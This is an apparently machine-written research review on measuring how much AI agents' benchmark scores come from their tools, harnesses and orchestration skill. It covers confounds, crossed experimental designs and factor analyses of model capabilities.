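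Neither benchmark scores the decision to build a tool. Xia and colleagues tell the model to make tools, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy count how many an agent makes without judging whether each was worth making. An agent that solves a one-off problem by hand may have made the better choice. The locked-door game of Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues comes closer to scoring this decision because building involves a known trade-off, but the game doesn't involve writing programs.

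Tests that combine the skills are also scarce. EvolveTool-Bench has one task per session that requires several abilities together, and only four of the eight such tasks in its main experiment had a reliable check. None of the benchmarks in the table below gives separate scores for selecting, chaining and building tools on the same tasks, so they can't show whether an agent that is good at one is good at the others. Their main scores also don't subtract what the model could have done without tools.

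| Benchmark | Selection | Chaining | Building | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolFailBench* | Whether to call a tool | Not scored | Not scored | Choosing from a large library |
| Li, skill selection | Which of up to 200 skills | Not scored | Not scored | Whether any tool is needed; using the one chosen |
| Anand and Chattaraj, canary tools | Avoiding six kinds of unsuitable copy | Only through task success | Not scored | Whether a "wrong" choice did any harm |
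| *KaliBench* | Naming the right program | Not scored | Not scored | Whether the command works when run |
| Liu and colleagues, AgentOrch | Part of the step score | Order, arguments, branches and effects | Not scored | Good routes that differ from the reference |
| Li and colleagues, Tool Decathlon | Only through the final result | Only through the final result | Not scored | Which skill caused a failure |
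| Xia and colleagues, Tool-Genesis | Left to a fixed agent | Left to a fixed agent | Making tools on request | Deciding to build; using one's own tools |
| Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, EvolveTool-Bench | Reusing earlier tools | One task per session, half of them checked | Making tools when supplied ones fall short | Whether a tool was worth building |

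## How much of an agent's score comes from its tools?

Evaluators can estimate the tools' contribution by running the same model on the same tasks with and without them, then subtracting one score from the other. The difference is the effect of adding those tools to that model in that harness, and it doesn't measure how well the model orchestrates them.

### Defining tool gain

Tool gain is the change in a model's expected score when a tester adds a stated set of tools and keeps the other conditions the same. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, gives the general form of this comparison in a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills (here, saved instructions or programs that an agent can load). Agents give different results from one run to the next, so let $\mu_a(x)$ be the average score on task $x$ over many runs in configuration $a$. If configuration 1 has the tools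 and configuration 0 lacks them, the tool gain is

$$G = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x)\big],$$

where the average is over a stated population of tasks.

How much a tool adds to the score depends on which tools the agent already has. A search engine adds less to an agent that already has another one. Replacing a poor search tool with a better one can raise the score even if the agent would have done better with no search tool, so a gain from a replacement doesn't show that the tool is worth having. Some tasks, such as moving a transcript into Salesforce, are impossible without tools. On those tasks, the tool gain equals the whole score, so it doesn't separate the model's contribution from that of the tools.

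Tool gain also includes effects unrelated to calling a tool, because a list of tool descriptions lengthens the prompt and can change what a model does even if it never uses the tools. Tool gain also depends on the quality of the tools. In SkillsBench, a benchmark that Zhang reviews, skills that people had prepared for the tasks raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. When agents used skills they had written themselves, they scored lower than with no skills in all three setups the researchers tested.

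Tools can raise an agent's average score while making it worse at some tasks, but those tasks are hard to count when each is run only a few times. Suppose a tool has no effect, and an agent succeeds half the time on every task with or without it. If a tester runs each task three times with the tool and three times without, about 34% of tasks will have fewer successes with the tool by chance alone. Adding more tasks would only make that 34% estimate more precise, although the true figure is zero. Testers can instead run each task more times or report an uncertainty range for the tool's effect on each task.

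### Why comparing runs by tool use misleads

Many testers have records of only one configuration, in which the agent could choose whether to use a tool. Comparing the runs where it used the tool with the runs where it didn't is an unreliable way to measure the tool's effect, because the agent's own choices determined which runs went into each group.

In an invented example, a model faces 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Without a tool, it answers 90% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones correctly. Using the tool makes no difference on easy questions but doubles success on hard ones to 40%. The model sensibly uses the tool on 80 of the hard questions and 10 of the easy ones.

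| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model used the tool | 10 | 80 | 9 + 32 = 41 | 46% |
| Model didn't use it | 90 | 20 | 81 + 4 = 85 | 77% |
| Tool available, all questions | 100 | 100 | 126 | 63% |
| Tool unavailable, all questions | 100 | 100 | 90 + 20 = 110 | 55% |

Having the tool available adds 8 points to the score, but comparing the top two rows makes it look as if the tool lowers the score by 31. If the model had used the tool mainly on easy questions, the same comparison would have made the tool look more helpful than it is.

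A natural fix is to pair each run in which the agent used the tool with a run on the same task without the tool. This removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but Zhang shows that it can still fail. Suppose all tasks are alike, the agent succeeds half the time, and the tool is useless, but the agent calls it only in runs that are already going well, perhaps to check a finished answer. Every run with a call then succeeds, while only half of the paired runs without the tool do, so the tool appears to add 50 percentage points to the success rate.

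Comparing paired runs on the same tasks can reverse the sign of a result. Zhang discusses an experiment on 17 models in which some models did better when they retrieved a skill than when they skipped it. But on the tasks where they retrieved a skill, these models did worse than in paired runs without skills. Neither comparison gives the causal effect of retrieving a skill.

To estimate the effect of a tool call, a tester has to control whether the call happens. One way is to save the agent's session just before the call, then continue it once with the call and once without, much as Ye branched saved sessions to test how agents respond when a tool fails. The tester must also state what the agent may do afterward, because if it can call the tool on the next turn, the experiment measures only the effect of a short delay.

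### Tools that use more computation

Agents with tools often use more computation, because they read search results, run code, try again, and may call other models. A higher score may come from this extra computation, which might have helped even without the tools.

In another invented case, a tool raises a model's score from 40% to 55% but triples the cost of each task. Without the tool but with three times its usual budget, the model would score 52%. The overall gain is therefore 15 points, and the gain at a fixed budget is 3. Both figures are correct. A developer can use the overall gain to predict the effect of switching the tool on, which includes the effect of the extra computation, while a buyer can use the fixed-budget gain to judge whether the tool is a better use of money than more attempts.

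Zhang recommends reporting the tool's overall effect and the resources used, and adding a fixed-budget comparison if the tester claims the tool is efficient. The tester has to set the budget beforehand because having the tool changes how much an agent uses. In one web-browsing study in the review, the advantage of more elaborate agents often disappeared after Hajimiri and colleagues let a plain agent take 15 steps instead of 10 and shortened the page descriptions it read. The budgets were only roughly equal, though the plain agent usually used less than the others.

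### ToolOrchestra: three tool sets on one exam

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to coordinate tools and larger models. They also compared several other models at three levels of tool access, which makes their results unusually useful here. One test used the text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other fields. The basic tools included web search, a search of local documents and a Python interpreter. The fullest set added models the agent could call, including GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and smaller models specialized in mathematics or code.

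| Model in charge | No tools | Basic tools | Basic tools and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.4% | 35.1% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7% | 19.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 4.7% | 30.6% |
| Orchestrator-8B (trained from Qwen3-8B) | Not tested | Not tested | 37.1% |

Basic tools added 11.7 points for GPT-5, 8.1 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 may have been better at deciding what to search for and when to compute, and it may also have understood more of what it found. A model that can't follow a paper on algebraic topology gains little from downloading it, however well it searches. We can't separate the effects of tool use and understanding from these scores. Adding tools also increased computation. Averaged over this exam and another benchmark, GPT-5's cost per problem rose from 6.2 to 30.2 cents, and GPT-5 was not tested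 without tools at the higher cost.

Adding other models changed the order completely. Qwen3-8B gained another 25.9 points and overtook GPT-5, which lost 13.9. Qwen3-8B had very little of the relevant knowledge itself and relied on GPT-5's, calling it an average of six times per problem across the paper's three benchmarks. Total tool gain is therefore a poor measure of orchestration here, since it would rank Qwen3-8B first (up 27.4 points), Opus second (up 22.9) and GPT-5 last (down 2.2).

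Qwen3-8B with its tools scored 7.2 points higher than GPT-5 without tools, but 4.5 points lower than GPT-5 with basic tools. Its lead over GPT-5 without tools may not reflect good coordination, since six calls to a strong model, plus search and code, might well beat one call even when poorly coordinated.

GPT-5's drop is easier to attribute to its choices. It still had the search tools and Python interpreter it had used to score 35.1%, so it could have ignored the added tools. Instead, it called GPT-5-mini an average of 5.6 times per problem and itself 2.7 times. Su and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward related models. The prompt may also explain it. In a pilot with the same prompt template, they told the orchestrating model to get the best results at the lowest cost, and GPT-5-mini is cheap. GPT-5's average cost did fall, from 30.2 to 17.8 cents. Whatever the cause, GPT-5 selected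 its tools poorly when it was able to do better, so the drop looks more like a result of propensity than a limit on ability.

### What training the orchestrator changed

Orchestrator-8B gives a cleaner comparison, because it was trained from Qwen3-8B and both models had the same tools in the test. Training raised the score by 6.5 points, from 30.6% to 37.1%. It also cut the average cost per problem from 27.6 to 9.2 cents and calls to GPT-5 from 6.0 to 1.6.

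During training, the model worked on problems with tools and received a reward only for correct answers. The reward also depended on cost, speed and the user's stated preferences among tools. Su and colleagues varied the available tools and their prices from one problem to the next so that the model would learn to read the tool descriptions instead of memorizing which tool to use. The model scores higher while spending a third as much, so it has probably learned something about choosing tools.

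But Orchestrator-8B's training data included GeneralThought-430K, a collection of general reasoning problems, as well as synthetic tool tasks. Some of the 6.5 points may therefore come from better reasoning. The missing entries in the table would help settle this. Qwen3-8B scored 27.4 points higher with the fullest set of tools than with none. If Orchestrator-8B scores $x$ without tools, its gain is $37.1 - x$, which exceeds 27.4 only if $x$ is below 9.7. If it scored 4% without tools, most of its improvement would appear only when it has them, but at 10% its gain from tools would be no larger than Qwen3-8B's.

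The researchers also replaced the models that Orchestrator-8B could call with ones it hadn't used in training, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o. Orchestrator-8B scored 22.0% on the exam and Qwen3-8B scored 12.6%. The 9.4-point lead is larger than before, which is good evidence that training taught Orchestrator-8B more than how particular models behave. On FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the swap lowered Orchestrator-8B's score only from 76.3% to 73.8%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 68.9% to 34.9%.

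The same test shows how much of the exam score depends on the models being called. Orchestrator-8B had the same weights and basic tools in both versions, but it scored 15.1 points lower when GPT-5 was no longer among the models it could call. The test also doesn't rule out the reasoning explanation, since a better reasoner would make better use of unfamiliar models too.

One way around that problem is to improve the choice of tools without training the model. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) gives an untrained Qwen3-8B a written handbook, which another model helps compile from earlier successes and failures. The handbook has advice on when to search, write code or answer, and estimates of each available model's performance and cost on particular kinds of work. In a setup copied from ToolOrchestra, the untrained model with the handbook scored 84.3% on FRAMES, against 76.3% for the trained model. On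 a sample of 100 tasks, removing the handbook cut the score from 85% to 71% and raised the total cost from \$9.30 to \$122.90.

Since the weights never changed, better general reasoning can't explain this gain. With only 100 tasks, the estimate of the gain is imprecise (roughly 3 to 25 points if the two sets of runs were independent), and the handbook may include some help with the tasks. The gain also suggests that part of what looks like poor orchestration is ignorance, because an agent that has never seen the available models at work can't know which of them is bad at chemistry.

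### Changing only the harness

Testers can hold the model and tasks fixed and change the harness instead. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The baseline harness was ReAct, a standard form of the agent loop. In the second, the model took turns as planner, actor and rater, and the rater could send work back. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools and then carried it out. Each model attempted each question three times in each harness, with extended reasoning off.

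These success rates are for the harder of the two levels tested and exclude runs affected by a software fault involving Anthropic's web tool.

| Model | ReAct (different tools) | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

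The largest gap is 28 points, for Opus 4.7. Starace presents it as the effect of the harness, but acknowledges that the ReAct harness also had different tools, with a web browser in place of the search tool and no text editor. The other two harnesses had identical tools, and Opus scored almost the same in both. So nearly all of the gap is between ReAct and the other two harnesses, where both the tools and the loop differed, and the browser could explain it as easily as the loop.

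The software fault affected only the Claude models, and only in the two harnesses with the search tool. If the affected runs count as failures, Opus's best score drops from 84% to 70% and the gap halves to 14 points. Excluding those runs is fair only if they would have succeeded about as often as the rest, and nobody knows whether they would have.

Some models' scores differed clearly between the two harnesses, even though the tools were identical. Haiku scored 26 points higher with a rater than with a plan made in advance, while Gemini scored 11 points lower. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but at this level they didn't do so consistently.

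METR faced the same problem in its research on time horizons, which estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and less on the others, and that it treats the resulting horizons as reasonable lower bounds. This caution is sensible, but without a controlled comparison nobody can tell how large the gap is between these bounds and the models' true abilities, or whether it is the same for each model.

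### When the harness does the task

A harness can also do the model's work for it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked various models to write harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini to use on 3,900 questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. For example, a question might ask where Anne will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. Each model writing a harness could see a labeled sample of 5% of the questions and revise its harness any number of times.

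GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% with a plain prompt. It averaged 76% over 57 runs with these harnesses and scored 91% with the best one. It gained 17 to 22 points when it wrote its own harness, which means that much of the improvement didn't require a stronger model to write the harness.

In the best run, ordinary code answered 86% of the questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. The builder had noticed that many questions follow patterns, such as whether a character saw the object move, and had written rules to answer them. In another run, Claude Opus 4.7's harness answered nearly every question in code and scored 88%. GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing to that result, although it is nominally GPT-5.4-mini's score. If Opus had written the same code as a tool and GPT-5.4-mini had called it, GPT-5.4-mini would at least have made the decision to use it.

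Weaker models have more to gain from this kind of help. Five of the same builders improved GPT-5.4-mini by an average of 26 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76%, by 11. Every builder also lowered Gemini's score on at least one of the four benchmarks. A smaller gain for a stronger model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it uses help less well, because it has fewer mistakes to fix and the help can turn more of its correct answers into wrong ones.

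### Dividing the credit between two components

When two parts of a harness do overlapping jobs, there may be no correct way to divide credit for the score between them. The clearest example is *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 44 office tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. It separately varied a set of "skills", which are documents explaining the commands for each service, and a general prompt with ten rules, such as processing every item and never leaking confidential information.

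Six models in a harness called OpenClaw completed between 0% and 8% of the ordinary tasks with neither component, and 39% to 63% with both. The low scores were due more to missing information than to a lack of ability. Many runs ended within three steps, and agents often invented commands.

For the more capable models with complete data, either component alone was enough to reach about 55% to 60%, and adding the other made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% with neither and 56% with both, and the reported interaction between the two was −60 points. These figures imply that the two components averaged 58 points each when used alone:

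$$0 + 58 + 58 - 60 = 56.$$

Whichever a tester adds first, the skills or the prompt, will get credit for nearly the whole improvement, and the other will seem to add nothing. The effects probably overlap because the prompt's rules, though general, mention the commands for creating a document or sending an email, and a capable model can evidently build on those. But for the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the combined improvement was roughly the sum of the two separate ones.

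How much the harness mattered also depended on these two components. Without either, GPT-5.4 completed 30% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and 1% in OpenClaw, probably because Codex has its own tool definitions. With both, the harnesses that Li and colleagues compared this way scored within 6 points of each other.

To save money, the researchers tested all four combinations for only 5 of 11 pairings of model and harness, so the overlap may not be general. They also wrote the ten rules after studying failures on largely the same tasks, so the improvement on new tasks could be smaller.

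### Harnesses and measured safety

A harness can change how safe a model appears. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses. Two of the harnesses changed the average score by less than 2 points. The third, which splits a question among several workers and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, but its effect varied widely between models. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, it made Claude Opus 4.6 look 16.8 points less safe and Llama 4 18.8 points safer.

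This is partly because splitting up a multiple-choice question often removed the answer options before the workers saw it, so they were answering a different kind of question. In ClawsBench, agents in OpenClaw without the added components took unsafe actions in at most 4% of safety trials, largely because they could hardly act. With both components, the rate was 7% to 23%.

### A design that would separate the contributions

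These experiments mostly fail in the same way, by changing two things together or leaving out the combination that would have settled the matter. A crossed design avoids this by testing every model with every tool set in every harness, on the same tasks. The average score of model $m$ with tool set $t$ in harness $h$ is then

$$\mu_{mth} = \mu + M_m + T_t + H_h + (MT)_{mt} + (MH)_{mh} + (TH)_{th} + (MTH)_{mth}.$$

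Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $M_m$, $T_t$ and $H_h$ are the average effects of the model, the tools and the harness. The paired terms cover combinations that do better or worse than those averages predict. $(MT)_{mt}$ is large if a model benefits from a tool set more than other models do, and $(MH)_{mh}$ is large if a harness suits one model but not another, as with Haiku and Gemini. The last term covers effects that depend on all three together. Tool gain for one model in one harness is $\mu_{mth} - \mu_{m0h}$, where 0 stands for no tools.

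None of these terms is orchestration. A model might have a large $(MT)_{mt}$ because it picks tools well or because it understands their output. To separate these, one of the harnesses should take the choice away from the model and call tools according to a fixed script. The difference

$$O_{mt} = \mu_{mt,\text{free}} - \mu_{mt,\text{script}}$$

is the value of letting the model choose, compared with that script. It can be negative. ToolOrchestra allows a rough version of this calculation if the script is simply to hand every question to GPT-5 with basic tools, which scored 35.1%. Measured against that, the choices made with the fullest tool set were worth −13.9 points for GPT-5, −4.5 for Qwen3-8B and +2.0 for Orchestrator-8B. This is only a yardstick, since the GPT-5 that the agents could call may not have had tools of its own, and a 2-point lead with no margin of error is not much to rely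 on. Still, it is closer to a measure of orchestration than tool gain is, and it puts Qwen3-8B below the simplest possible policy.

A fuller version of the ToolOrchestra experiment might look like this:

| Factor | Settings | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5; Qwen3-8B; Qwen3-8B trained only on general reasoning; Orchestrator-8B | Separates better reasoning from better use of tools |
| Tool set | None; basic tools; other models; basic tools and other models | Separates borrowed knowledge from search and computation |
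| Harness | Plain loop; plan, then execute; fixed script | Separates the model's choices from the harness's |

That makes 48 combinations, though four are redundant because a script has nothing to choose when there are no tools. Running the other 44 five times on each of 100 tasks would take 22,000 runs, about three and a half times as many as Starace planned. The experiment would also need a tool-by-tool check that the harnesses offer the same things.

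The number of tasks matters because comparing two models' tool gains means comparing two differences, each with its own error. If success rates are near 50% and each combination of model and tools gets one independent run on each of 100 tasks, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points for one model's tool gain and 20 points for the difference between two models' gains. Using the same tasks throughout should narrow both margins. Extra runs reduce the error from the agents' randomness, but more tasks are needed to show whether the result holds beyond this set.

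Comparing gains in percentage points can also mislead when models start far apart, because a model at 88% has only 12 points left to gain. Testers can also analyze the odds of success, as Starace did. A rise from 50% to 72% and a rise from 88% to 95% each multiply the odds by about 2.6. If one model seems to benefit more from tools in points but not in odds, the difference may only reflect the models' starting scores.

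Two practical choices would affect the result as much as the statistics. Testers should develop the harnesses on separate tasks and spend similar effort adapting them to each model, or the comparison will favor whichever model they tuned for. They should also run the main comparisons both without a spending limit and under a common cap. If this costs too much, dropping an entire model or harness would be better than skipping the combinations with only one component added. ClawsBench skipped those combinations for most of its pairings, so it can show that its two components together helped those agents, but not which of them was needed.

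## Does orchestration vary independently of a model's general ability?

A crossed experiment can show how well one model chooses its tools, but testing whether that skill varies independently of other abilities requires results from many models.

Four kinds of evidence would favor a separate ability:

1. Different tests of orchestration agree with each other more closely than with tests of other skills.
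2. Some models are good at orchestration and poor at other things, and some are the reverse.
3. Training that improves orchestration leaves base task skill largely unchanged, or the other way round.
4. An orchestration score helps predict how models will do on new agent tasks, beyond what general ability already predicts.

The first requires orchestration tests that differ in format and subject, because two versions of one test would agree anyway. The second is easy to satisfy by accident, since a small set of models will often look lopsided. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that among seven models, those that did better on one safety benchmark tended to do worse on another (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models there was almost no relationship (+0.02).

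### How factor analysis works

Researchers can look for the first kind of evidence with factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence. They treat each model as a test-taker and look for a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Many use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among models, then the next-best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

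Suppose many models take two tests of tool use and two tests of knowledge, with these invented correlations:

| | Tools 1 | Tools 2 | Knowledge 1 | Knowledge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tools 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Knowledge 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Knowledge 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The first component weights all four tests equally. Its size is the sum of any row, $1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3$, out of a total of 4, so it explains 75% of the variation. The second component contrasts the tool tests with the knowledge tests. Its size is $1 + 0.8 - 0.6 - 0.6 = 0.6$, or 15% of the variation. The other two explain 5% each.

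Now suppose that every pair of tests has the same correlation, two-thirds. The first component is again $1 + 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 3$, or 75%, but the tool tests are no more correlated with each other than with the other tests. The first component can therefore be large whether or not there is a separate tool ability. The evidence is in the remaining components, where a tool dimension can appear only if the collection includes several tool tests. Researchers often decide which components to take seriously by comparing them with the components of random data in a table of the same size.

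### The general factor in language models

Most studies of language models find a large general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one that explained 66% of the variation across 12 tests, but fitting the data well also required a weaker second factor for knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor was enough for ten widely used benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one factor that explained almost 70% of the variation, and up to two more that were larger than random data would produce.

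The highest figure comes from cybersecurity, where *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the first component explains 95% of the variance in scores, but from only ten models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) is an exception, as it found three factors: comprehension, language modeling (predicting text) and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), that study covered 29 models, and comprehension correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5 with the other two factors. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that this result conflicts with Ilić and Gignac's because researchers haven't yet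 assembled tests that cover the relevant abilities broadly enough.

Much of the general factor may reflect progress over time. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models released in the same month, but both improve from year to year. If release date accounts for 80% of the variation in each score, the scores will have a correlation of 0.8 across all the models. The primate comparison had a similar limitation, because it was between species rather than individuals.

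Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives this warning about its correlations between benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The first criterion requires this comparison, but Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and had no category for tool use.

To reduce the effect of time, Krakauer divided the models by release period. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024. Krakauer links the drop to models that specialize in reasoning and hand some of it to tools. But the later group had only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would typically produce a first component that explains about 60%. Krakauer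 acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. None of the four benchmarks tested tool use.

### A second dimension tied to agent work

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the variation in benchmark scores that remained after accounting for a general component. It used data from an index of 39 benchmarks, keeping only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component, general capability, explained about half the variation. The second was only just larger than random data would produce, but it had a recognizable pattern, with positive weights on simulated office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on video understanding, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics.

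Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on this component, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest, hence the name "Claudiness". The component may reflect a separate skill at agent work or just one company's priorities, and the two are hard to tell apart with so few developers. Epoch AI also estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. A Claude model's missing scores could therefore be based largely on other Claude models, which would make the family look more distinctive than it is.

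Other analyses show that a component can easily depend on which models are included. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which covered eight developers, removing Meta's models changed one benchmark's weight on the first component from +0.33 to −0.10. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that the second component of a programming benchmark mostly separated 2024 agents from 2025 agents. They also found that only the first two components remained consistent when they split the models into different groups.

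Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives performance on everything, from a "contingent" world, where developers separately improve many unrelated abilities at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Even if orchestration has tracked general ability so far, in a contingent world it could diverge from it as soon as one developer invests more heavily in orchestration than others do.

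In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) sorted a larger sample of agent benchmarks into programming, research and reasoning, office work, navigating screens and websites, and function calling (selecting and calling tools). Across 55 models, the first component explained 55% of the variation, and it took three to reach 80%. When they analyzed individual benchmarks instead of groups, the first component explained only 25% to 34%.

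These lower figures could come from separate abilities or from missing scores. Krsteski and colleagues filled in a group's average wherever a model had no result. Suppose scores in five groups all correlate with each other at 0.8, so that the first component explains 84% of the variance. Replacing a random half of the scores in each group with that group's average would lower the correlations to 0.4 and the first component's share to 52%, even though the models' abilities hadn't changed.

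The best results on function calling averaged 97%, which makes strong models hard to tell apart. The researchers also kept the best harness for each model on each benchmark, so some of the variation may come from the harnesses. They don't link any of the later components to tool use.

| Study | Models | Tests | First component or factor | Further dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | One weaker factor |
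| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
| Krakauer, complete data | 19 | 5 | 90% | None |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% | None |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% | One, borderline |
| Krsteski and colleagues, groups | 55 | 5 groups | 55% | Three components reach 80% |
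| Krsteski and colleagues, benchmarks | 162–169 | 9–28 | 25–34% | Four to eight components reach 80% |

### Does training one skill leave the other unchanged?

Training experiments avoid some of these problems because they compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short programs that divide a question among helper agents. The helpers were copies of the model from before this training, so the training couldn't make them better at solving problems.

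The researchers tested the model on 688 questions, both when it answered alone without tools and when it had to delegate to helpers. On the 200 questions from HotpotQA, the helpers could search the web but the model answering alone could not. The lower half of this table leaves those questions out.

| Questions | How the model worked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 688 | Alone | 71.5% | 77.2% |
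| All 688 | Delegating | 75.9% | 88.1% |
| 488 in mathematics and science | Alone | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| 488 in mathematics and science | Delegating | 73.6% | 90.0% |

Delegation improved much more, but training also made the model better at answering alone. This may be because the training examples included another model's reasoning about each question, as well as the programs that other model wrote.

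A second round of training used 712 examples selected for sound delegation. It raised the number of correct answers by 18 when the model delegated and by 3 when it worked alone. This is closer to what the third criterion requires, but the difference between the two gains is only 15 questions out of 688 and could be due to chance.

The untrained model's results also bear on the second criterion. It solved 84 of 90 competition mathematics problems alone, but only 65 when it had to delegate to copies of itself. Delegating evidently required something that solving the problems did not, much as using a stick made the maze harder for apes. But this compares two ways of working in one model, and the second criterion also requires other models with the opposite profile.

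### What the other experiments add

Most of the other experiments lack one of the comparisons needed:

- **Trained orchestrators:** Su and colleagues did not test their trained model without tools, so the third criterion remains open.
- **Workflow training:** Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of workflows written in advance by an average of 12.2 points in five models, but report the effect only on workflow tasks.
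- **Tool discovery:** larger models in Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues' tests often solved more problems while trying fewer tools, which looks like a dissociation but was at least partly a matter of propensity.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) likewise found that most mismatches between needing a tool and calling one arose in the step from recognizing the need to acting on it. A model's propensity to call tools could alone therefore make its tool selection scores diverge from its general ability.

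Orchestration may not be a single ability. *LiveMACE* (2026) tests agents in changing markets, where Qwen3-Max was the worst of four models at finding the right tools, but 98% of its calls were valid. Four models are too few to show whether skill at finding tools often differs from skill at calling them. If it does, the results of orchestration tests could differ from each other as much as they differ from the results of tests of other skills.

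None of these studies tests the first criterion properly, because that would require giving the same large set of models several orchestration tests and several tests of other skills. The fourth criterion is also untested. A researcher could test it by fitting

$$\text{new task score} = a + bG + cO,$$

where $G$ is a general ability score and $O$ is an orchestration score, and checking whether including $O$ improves predictions for models and tasks that played no part in the fitting.

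Adding $O$ could improve the prediction even if orchestration isn't a separate ability. Suppose success on the new task depends entirely on general ability, and $G$ and $O$ are both imperfect measures of it. If the random error in each has a quarter of the variance of the ability itself, $G$ alone explains 80% of the variation in the new scores, while $G$ and $O$ together explain 89%, because combining two noisy measurements reduces the error. A fair comparison would check whether adding $O$ helps more than adding another equally reliable test that doesn't involve tools.

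### Could coding and other skills explain the difference?

Agents often have to write correct code or tool arguments, keep track of a long history and follow detailed instructions. Scores on two orchestration tests might therefore correlate only because both tests require these skills. Coding can also vary separately from other abilities. Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming benchmark and a benchmark of difficult general knowledge, though in a small number of models. So even if orchestration tests measure something distinct from general ability, it could be coding.

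The workflow training results support this explanation. Liu and colleagues' training raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 28.6% to 42.0% and reduced the share of runs that couldn't be scored, such as those with invalid workflows, from 43.9% to 17.1%. Among scorable runs, accuracy was about 51% both before and after training. Across all five models, average accuracy on scorable runs rose from about 43% to 46%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from writing workflows that run. But this comparison could hide some improvement in planning if the newly valid workflows were for harder procedures.

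Coding alone is unlikely to explain Epoch AI's second component. Seven benchmarks made up about 80% of the component's total weight, and SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of fixing software, was not among them. An ability to handle long histories might explain it, though, because office work and operating a computer take many steps.

In *DynaFlow*, the share of programs that passed one helper's results to another with instructions for using them rose from 13% to 98% after training. This is a change in tool chaining, and passing a result along in a short program takes little coding skill. But the model might have done this before training if instructed to, in which case training changed its habits rather than its ability.

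Researchers could check the coding explanation by measuring how far two orchestration tests still agree among models with equal coding scores. If the two tests correlate with each other at $r_{12}$ and each correlates with a coding test at $r_c$, the remaining correlation is

$$\frac{r_{12} - r_c^2}{1 - r_c^2}.$$

Suppose the two orchestration tests correlate at 0.8. If each also correlates with coding at 0.9, the correlation that remains after controlling for coding is about −0.05, so coding accounts for all their agreement. If each correlates with coding at only 0.6, the remaining correlation is about 0.69, and the tests share something that coding doesn't explain. The same calculation works for long-context and instruction-following tests.

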